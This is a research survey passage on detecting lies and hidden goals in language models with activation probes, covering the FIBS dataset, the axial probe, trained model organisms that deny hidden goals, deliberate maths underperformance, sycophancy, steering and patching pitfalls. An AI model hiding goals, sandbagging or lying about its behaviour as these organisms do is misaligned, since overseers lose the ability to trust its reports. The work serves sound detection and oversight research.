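Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make the most thorough attempt so far to separate lying from the text of the lie. They set aside intent and try to detect statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if at least one of these holds:

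- *Contextual evidence.* The earlier text clearly establishes it. For example, a coding assistant has just received a report that a test failed.
- *Neutral elicitation.* The model contradicts it under some pressure or incentive, but states it reliably when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- *Training-instilled belief.* The model has learned to predict a body of text that it could not predict well without absorbing the fact.

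If the coding assistant now reports that the test passed, the transcript alone reveals the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a *contextual* falsehood. Labeling an *introspective* falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, depends on something researchers know about the model. The objections of Smith and colleagues still apply to neutral elicitation, because it assumes that the model keeps its belief when the pressure returns.

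Contextual lies are much easier to collect, because one label works for every model. The researchers' dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of them with lies. About three quarters come from existing collections with a follow-up question added. For example, after an assistant has answered a question, the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer was false, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is honest, and the labels swap if it was true. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting "Yes" or a false first answer.

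Most of the other examples come from deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, and long conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. The dataset also controls for length and number of messages. The researchers used a stronger model as the judge and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The dataset's main weakness is a lack of realism, because the settings are largely artificial and the probed models wrote almost none of the text.

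### A probe that reads across layers and tokens

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on FIBS. The most powerful, the *axial probe*, is a small transformer that takes another model's activations as its input:

1. Record the activations at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, for every token in the last question and answer.
2. Compress each activation to 256 numbers. The result is a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other.
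3. Let each token draw on earlier tokens at the same layer, then let each layer draw on the other layers at the same token. Do this four times, with different learned weights.
4. Compute a single score for lying at the last token.

Working along one side of the grid at a time saves computation. For 200 tokens and six layers, comparing every point in the grid with every other takes 1,200² = 1,440,000 comparisons, while separate steps for tokens and layers take 6 × 200² + 200 × 6² = 247,200. Attention pooling weights the tokens of a single layer and combines them once, so it can't relate signals at different layers. The axial probe can, but it needs more parameters. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the axial probe has 7.6 million, compared with about 31,000 for six linear probes together.

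To judge a denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then run the probe twice, once with each answer filled in, and subtract:

contrast = score("Yes.") − score("No.")

If the model has lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the contrast should be positive. It should be negative after an honest denial, because "Yes" is then true and "No" is false. Suppose a lying model's scores are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", for a contrast of 0.7. If talk of secret goals raises both scores by 0.05, the contrast is still 0.7. The contrast therefore avoids false alarms caused by the mere topic of deception, as long as the topic affects both scores equally.

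### The same denial from two models

The central experiment uses *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one from Qwen3.6-27B with the goal of promoting Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. Its system prompt says whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 answers to questions about such chips, and never recommended it to free customers. It denied the goal in all 92 interrogations, but stated it in its private reasoning almost every time.

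The researchers compared its denials to enterprise customers with those of another organism, which truthfully denied having the same goal. They first removed the private reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed cut-off, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The labels in FIBS depend only on text, so the probe could not have learned from them which model had which goal. Something in the activations must have distinguished the two models. But the models also have different weights, and any general difference between their activations might shift the probe's scores.

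Comparing statements from a single model removes this possibility. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight organisms, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues, about their own hidden goal and about goals that only other organisms had. Denying the first is a lie and denying the second is honest. For comparison, they also measured how strongly each organism leaned towards "No" when they asked whether it had responded truthfully:

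self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

A model may always answer "Yes" and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic's researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
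| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe distinguishes true from false denials within most of the organisms, so a difference in weights can't be the whole explanation. But Bird Labs is the easiest case. For the typical organism, the probe misses more than half of the lies at this cut-off, and the model's own leaning towards "No" is about as informative as the probe. An average of six simple linear probes did nearly as well, with a median AUROC of 0.90 against the axial probe's 0.91, so the axial design adds little here.

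Comparing own-goal and other-goal denials introduces a new difference, because the questions differ. Comparing the two kinds of Bird Labs customer avoids this, since the weights and the question about the goal stay the same and only one word of the system prompt changes. When the model spoke to free customers, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the Bird Labs goal. A probe that reacted only to the company's name should have flagged far more.

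Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in effect believes it has no such goal when it speaks to free customers. But the AUROC for separating these denials from honest ones was 0.75, well above chance. Either some trace of the goal remains, or part of the score comes from the question's topic.

The maths organism is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that it doesn't believe it has the goal when it denies having it, partly because it writes in its reasoning that it is trained to underperform, not simply that it underperforms. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also detected only 6% of its lies. If the researchers are right, many of these denials aren't lies. But it is risky to treat a probe's failure as evidence that the model lacks the belief, because a faulty probe would also fail, and the oracle reads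 the same model's activations.

When the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC for the maths organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the model now believes it has the goal. But the transcript now also contains a wrong answer to a maths question, so the lie has become partly contextual, and FIBS trains probes to detect contextual lies.

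Two other tests rely on different evidence of belief. In one, a model gave the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then switched when it saw a misleading answer key. The axial probe detected these switches almost perfectly in Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. In the other, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Both tests are weaker evidence than the identical denials because their honest and false answers differ in what they say. The honest political answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, and some of the probes' success may reflect the topic.

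The FIBS probes also did well at detecting sabotage by AI agents, at a small fraction of the cost of having a language model read everything the agents did.

### Why an earlier test found much weaker signals

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the same seven organisms, some of them in two versions. They showed that the organisms held the relevant beliefs. For example, the organism that believes the user is a woman denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente* when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. They also kept only lies for which the model's reasoning mentioned the belief.

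They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements recognized as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. The method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.52 on the organisms. The researchers' own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

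Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they often ranked lies above honest statements even with badly placed cut-offs. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-offs on ordinary responses, which may score quite differently from answers about hidden goals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the Did-You-Lie probe with their own probes by AUROC, using honest answers to control questions:

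| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | One linear probe trained on FIBS | Axial probe trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from AuditBench, an earlier collection of hidden behaviours | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Two that assume the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.95 |
| One that underperforms at maths | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.94 |

The ranges show how much the linear probe depends on the layer. The median improved by 0.19. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a gain of 0.09 to the probe's design if they use the best layer and 0.21 if they use the worst, so the design could explain anything from about half of the improvement to all of it. Any remainder may come from the training data, but the two teams also used different questions, different control statements and partly different models, and no one has separated these effects.

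In this comparison, the axial probe's input also included the organism's private reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal, so a person who read the reasoning could have caught these lies too. Without the reasoning, the median was 0.91 on a slightly different set of statements. That result is better evidence that the probe detects a belief the text doesn't reveal.

### What the probes may be reading instead

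A false statement usually differs from a true one in more ways than whether the speaker believes it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes for this problem. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from the characters and from the models' ordinary assistant persona.

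Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claims as lies if the ordinary assistant believes otherwise. Smith and colleagues would call some of these claims fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that a false claim can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for making it.

In the original data, a probe could succeed by detecting the flat-earther prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers, "the Earth is a globe" and "the Earth is flat", after the same prompt. Many of the probes then failed. To find out why, they built tests in which truth goes against three properties that normally accompany it:

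- *Likelihood.* The prompt shows several wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds the next false answer more probable than the true one.
- *A character's belief.* The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- *Obedience.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it.

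All eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction, passed all three tests. This suggests that the training data caused many of the failures, and that fixing them doesn't always require a more complicated probe.

The tests did not include the axial probe, but they show which explanations its results leave open:

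| What a probe may detect | A control that excludes it | Evidence for the FIBS probes |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the statement | The same denial from a lying and an honest model | AUROC of 0.995 |
| Which model is speaking | Lies and honest denials from one model | Median AUROC of 0.91 |
| The subject of the question | The same question when the goal is active and inactive | Few false alarms, but an AUROC of 0.75 remains |
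| An instruction to deceive | Lies without such an instruction | The organisms' prompts contain none |
| How likely the answer is | False answers that are more likely than true ones | Open |
| A trained habit of concealment | A model that hides a goal without saying anything false | Open |

The probe may be detecting likelihood. This is a serious possibility because the contrast score compares the probe's output on "Yes" and "No" after the question about truthfulness. If a model that has just lied leans slightly towards "No", then "Yes" is a less expected answer, and a probe that detects unexpected answers would give the right result. The self-report measures this leaning directly, and it does about as well as the probe overall.

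Self-report is much better than the axial probe on the organisms that assume the user's gender, while the probe is slightly better on four of the others. The probe also did well in the comparison with Cooney and colleagues, where no question followed the denial. So a reaction to the expected "Yes" or "No" can't explain all of the probe's success. A test with likely lies and unlikely truths would show how much of it that reaction explains.

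Concealment is harder to separate from lying, because every organism was trained to deny its own goal. A useful control would be an organism that changes the subject whenever someone asks about its goal. It would hide the goal without stating a falsehood, so a concealment detector should flag it and a lie detector should not.

None of these controls would show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the probes in these experiments observe activations without changing them. Boxo and colleagues did remove directions, but only from stored activations, before they trained a new classifier. They did not test whether removing those directions from a running model would change how it argues. Such a test is harder with the axial probe, which combines many layers and tokens and has no single direction to remove. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports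 that detecting deception and controlling it do not always succeed together.

Researchers could use the Bird Labs organism to test for a causal role, because the same weights produce both the lie and the apparently honest denial. They could patch activations from a denial to a free customer into the same denial to an enterprise customer, then ask the model whether it had responded truthfully. If the patch made the model less likely to answer "No", the activations would contain something the model uses when it reports on its own honesty. To show that the model also uses this when it decides to lie, researchers would need to patch before the denial and check whether the denial itself changes.

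## Head-to-head tests of probes, steering and causal interventions

Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means steered judgements of truth better than logistic regression did. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got their best deception detector from logistic regression. These results suggest that the difference of means is better for changing a property and logistic regression is better for reading it, but the two teams used different models, properties and measures, any of which could explain the contrast.

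Bajwa and Poesio therefore ran both methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three properties: deception, high stakes and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief instead of giving an accurate answer).

### One pipeline for three behaviours

The deception probes were trained on true statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive and are cut off before the end. The stakes probes were trained on high-stakes and low-stakes messages written by GPT-4o. Other researchers had already used both datasets. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a belief and asks what the assistant thinks. If the professor believes that 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic and "I think 18 − 12 = 6" is candid. In 29% of the candid training examples the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify some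 examples.

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes. Four combined either difference of means or logistic regression with either last-token or mean pooling, and the fifth used logistic regression with learned attention pooling. They chose one layer for detection and tested all five probes on data unlike the training data.

They then steered with three of the five directions: the two mean-pooled ones and the attention probe's. They added each direction at every token they steered, in a block of five consecutive layers, and measured the effect in two ways:

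- *The model's reading.* The model reads a finished transcript that lacks the behaviour and answers "YES" or "NO" to whether the behaviour is present. Steering applies only to the transcript, and the score is the normalised indirect effect, in which 1 is the full gap between the two classes.
- *The model's behaviour.* The model writes a new reply under steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers average 24 replies.

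| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC, out of distribution | Detection layer | Best steering direction, by the model's reading | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.722 | 12 | Difference of means | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.774 | 20 | Difference of means | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 19 | Logistic regression, attention pooling | 6–10 |

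The expected split appears for deception and stakes but reverses for sycophancy. The best detector for each behaviour led by a small margin, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top two probes overlap. None of these detectors would make a good alarm by itself, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% they caught 7.5% of deceptive examples, 5.1% of high-stakes ones and 20% of sycophantic ones.

The methods differ more clearly in steering. On real conversations, the largest push along the difference of means moved the model's reading of the stakes by 1.34 class gaps, compared with 0.68 for the attention direction and 0.32 for plain logistic regression. On the test where honest and deceptive answers are identical, logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.974, yet adding its direction steered the model slightly the wrong way, making it less likely to call a transcript deceptive.

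For stakes and sycophancy, the best layers for steering come well before the best layer for detection, possibly because a probe works best once the model has combined the evidence, while steering has to happen early enough for later layers to act on the change. Bajwa and Poesio chose both sets of layers using the difference of means, which gives that method a slight advantage.

### Sycophancy in the last word

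Sycophancy is less diffuse in these examples than it sounds, because the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word. Sycophancy depends on how a reply relates to the user's claim and to the truth, so the model still has to compare that word with the earlier text. But a probe can find the result near the end of the reply.

Averaging dilutes such a signal. Suppose a reply has 11 tokens, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the classes differ only at the answer token, by 3.3. A probe on the answer token has an AUROC of about 0.99. Averaging over all 11 tokens cuts the difference to 0.3 but the noise only to about 0.3, so the AUROC falls to 0.76. The real loss was smaller. For the difference of means, AUROC fell from 0.879 with the last token to 0.802 with the mean.

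The same dilution may explain the reversal in steering. Both mean-pooled directions average over many tokens at which the classes hardly differ, whereas the attention probe learned to weight the answer token heavily. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference of means, their best sycophancy detector, so they cannot tell whether the estimator or the pooling caused the reversal. A property that seems to belong to a whole text can be localized in the data researchers use to study it, and the best pooling method for those data may be wrong for ordinary conversations.

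They also did not check whether the probes can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement. A probe that only detects whether the reply repeats the user's claim would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that correct the user, and tie with the other 29%. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC would be

0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855

If the arithmetic test has the same mix as the training data, the best result, 0.879, is barely higher. The same probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples from the training topics, so on those examples it must have separated many of the honest agreements too.

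### When two measures of steering disagree

On the arithmetic set, adding the difference of means at a strength of 1 raised judged sycophancy from 1.04 to 9.42, a nearly perfect result by that measure. But the model became less likely to call a steered transcript sycophantic (its own reading moved by −0.92), and the coherence of its replies fell from 8.17 to 4.17. At half that strength, judged sycophancy was 1.12. At twice the strength, judged sycophancy was 1.00 and coherence fell to 1.00, its lowest possible score.

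An effect that appears at only one of the steering strengths tested is poor evidence that the direction represents sycophancy. Steering at that strength may have damaged the model in a way that made it repeat the user's number, and the judge would count the repetition as sycophancy regardless of the cause.

For stakes, the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. The largest intervention on real conversations changed the model's reading of the stakes by more than the full gap between classes, but raised the judged urgency of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. A model can apparently treat a situation as serious when asked about it and still answer much as before. The first measure matters for building a monitor, and the second for changing what a model writes.

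Bajwa and Poesio did not compare the judge's scores with human ratings. They also steered only examples that lacked the behaviour, so they did not test whether the directions could suppress deception or sycophancy that is already present. Their detection scores were lower than those in earlier work, which they attribute mainly to the model's size, but they have not tested this on a larger model.

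### Control tasks for probes

A probe may succeed because it has memorised the training examples rather than because the activations represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model, and gave each probe a second, meaningless task:

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Cat" might always count as a verb, and "ran" always as an adjective.
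2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels:

selectivity = accuracy(real labels) − accuracy(random labels)

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read.

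This version of the test, which Barez and colleagues still recommend, doesn't transfer directly to diffuse properties. It works because words from the training data recur in the test data, so a probe can use what it has memorised. Whole reviews and conversations rarely recur. If researchers assign random labels to whole texts, every probe will score about 50% on new texts, so selectivity will add no information beyond the ordinary score.

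The remedy is to randomise over something that does recur, such as topic, template or author. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation, when patched in, will recover the right answer. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

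A similar control would work for probes that predict a chatbot user's age. Researchers could shuffle the age labels among users who discuss the same topic and retrain a probe on them. If the retrained probe did as well as the original, the original was probably detecting topics.

Control tasks assume that activations cannot encode random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption. The objection is reasonable because an activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up that word's random label. The paper's prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

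A probe can also have high selectivity while detecting a feature that merely accompanies the property, which was the most common problem in the earlier cases. For example, a probe that detects film grain instead of age would fail on random labels and succeed on the real ones. Control tasks can expose memorisation, but detecting this problem requires matched examples or an out-of-distribution test.

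### Removing what a probe can read

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical information. They removed that information from BERT's activations with iterative null-space projection, which Boxo and colleagues later used with deception. They passed the altered activations to BERT's existing output layer and measured how well it could still predict words.

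The output layer stays fixed, so it cannot learn to compensate for the missing information, unlike the retrained classifiers in the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
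|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt the model. Removing part of speech, which the probes could also read, did hurt it. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

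The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. As a second control, the researchers gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other useful information.

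The words in this experiment were visible to BERT, which makes predicting them fairly easy. When BERT predicted hidden words instead, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered that by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point in both cases. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it was trained for. It may also use them in earlier layers, before the removal.

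Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge interventions on two criteria. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how well it preserves unrelated properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. The two scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores only 0.45.

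They also worry that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model itself uses a property, so their own method does without a probe. To make a model treat "the key" as plural, they change the activation *h* in whatever way most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". In the final layer, one step of size α is

h' = h + α(w_are − w_is)

where w_are and w_is are the model's output weights for the two words. By their measure, this method was more reliable than earlier ones.

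It has two drawbacks for diffuse properties. First, it needs words that express each value of the property, and no pair of words does this for lying or for the warmth of a review. Second, the formula directly promotes "are", so a change in the verb is not evidence that the model now represents the subject as plural. Only the separate completeness test could show that.

### Steering towards five hundred concepts

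*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on many more concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each combination of model and layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from a public list and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept. They used 144 examples per concept to train every method that needed labelled data.

A language model gave each steered response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method cannot score well by filling its answers with the concept and ignoring the question.

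| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

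The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Bajwa and Poesio found the same split between detection and steering for deception and stakes. A single direction can still do both well, as ReFT-r1's did. It was trained both to recognise the concept and to make the model write about it. Holmov and colleagues similarly got better control over a chatbot's assumptions by choosing directions for their effect.

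Even so, no method that changes activations worked as well as a written instruction to include the concept. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following the user's request, whichever method supplied the direction.

AxBench provides less evidence about diffuse properties than its size suggests. Word counts had a detection AUROC of 0.914, so most of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary. For example, a text about the Golden Gate Bridge usually names it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards concepts tied to single tokens and often misses more abstract ones. They also describe pooling inconsistently, as the maximum in one place and the mean in another, and the choice would matter a good deal for a property spread across a text.

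Integrated Gradients did worse than guessing when Wu and colleagues used it to score each token's contribution to a classifier and then pooled the scores. A method designed to locate the evidence for a concept may not be good at detecting whether the concept is present.

### A direction that passes every test

Patching avoids some of the problems of steering because it uses values from a real input. But when researchers patch only one direction, the combined activation can still be one that no input would produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can make a direction look important when the model does not use it.

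Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model's output equals the second. The first number is *disconnected*, because it differs between happy and sad texts but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is *dormant*, because changing it would change the output, but it is 0 for every real text. A happy text has the activation (1, 0), a sad text has (−1, 0), and the output is 0 for both.

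Now patch from the happy text into the sad one along u = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the two axes. The readings along *u* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along *u* | (0, 1) | 1 |
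| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching along *u* changes the output, even though replacing the whole activation does not, because the patch turns a difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant one.

Other methods also wrongly suggest that the output depends on mood, which it never does on real texts. A probe along *u* separates happy from sad texts perfectly, and adding a multiple of *u* raises the output. Directional ablation turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the output to −0.5, as if the model had lost information it used.

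The danger is greatest inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In the smallest GPT-2, the MLP expands each activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off just as John is giving something to someone. GPT-2 should complete such a sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for which name came first. They searched in one MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched that direction, the same direction without its disconnected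 part, and the whole activation:

| Where they patched | What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Running total | Direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Running total | Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
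| Running total | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, as in the two-number example. The effect of the direction in the running total hardly changes, which suggests that GPT-2 really uses that direction. No part of the running total is disconnected from everything later in the model, so the researchers treated a part as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task do not respond to it.

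The search found an effective direction in the MLP even after the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that the direction reflects the geometry of the activations rather than anything the MLP learned about names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information over many numbers, and that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction look false.

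Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which gives back *x*. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the one that carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues patched only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose to just 1.8.

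This objection depends on how the remainder is scaled. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, and the remainder is only 0.45 long. After rescaling, the patch produces (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the direction passes. According to the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but that does not follow from the patching formula. The toy network doesn't show that the test works either. Only one direction in it affects the output, so the supposedly false direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same remainder after rescaling and passes too.

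Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is harder to dismiss. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, because their own studies often reach far higher rates. However, the logit difference can fall a lot without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a single part that removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

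Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that fitting a direction this way may produce one that only returns the other prompt's answer. A direction should be fitted to many examples and tested on new ones.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues accept that distributed alignment search can find faithful directions. They recommend using it on the running total (the residual stream) and checking the results by other means. One easy check is to patch the whole activation. If one direction has a large effect and the whole activation has none, either the direction is misleading or something else in the activation normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is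 unlikely to be common, but cannot rule it out in every case.

### Searching without labels

All these methods start from a property that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder, which Long and colleagues used on deceptive instructions, instead learns its features from unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list *z* of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

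z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge λ for every active feature:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

This formula contains one activation from one token. It has no term connecting a token to its neighbours, so training does not favour a feature that stays active through a whole letter over one that fires on a single word. Features for tone or topic can still emerge, because the activation may contain information about earlier text, but a feature's benefit must outweigh its penalty at each token separately.

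Suppose λ is 1 and a feature for formality would reduce the error by 0.8 at each of a letter's 200 tokens. Using it throughout would remove 160 units of error but add a penalty of 200, so training favours leaving it off. A feature for the word "hereby" that removes 5 units of error at one token adds a penalty of only 1, so training favours using it. Training can therefore leave out a weak property present everywhere and keep a strong one present in a single place, even if the weak property explains far more in total.

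The features also have to be labeled afterwards, and poor labels can make good features look useless. AxBench relied on automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used training examples to choose the feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

To choose features, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, computed the share of a text's tokens at which each feature was active, then matched features to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. The lowest cut-off they considered was 5% of tokens, so a feature active at only three tokens of a 200-token post (1.5%) wouldn't count. This favours features that persist through a text, which suits a search for diffuse properties.

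On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did on AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier and that the comparison with LoRA is not exact. Most of the tags name topics, such as baseball, that particular words can reveal. Despite these scores, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage, more useful for checking a feature's label than for running a product.

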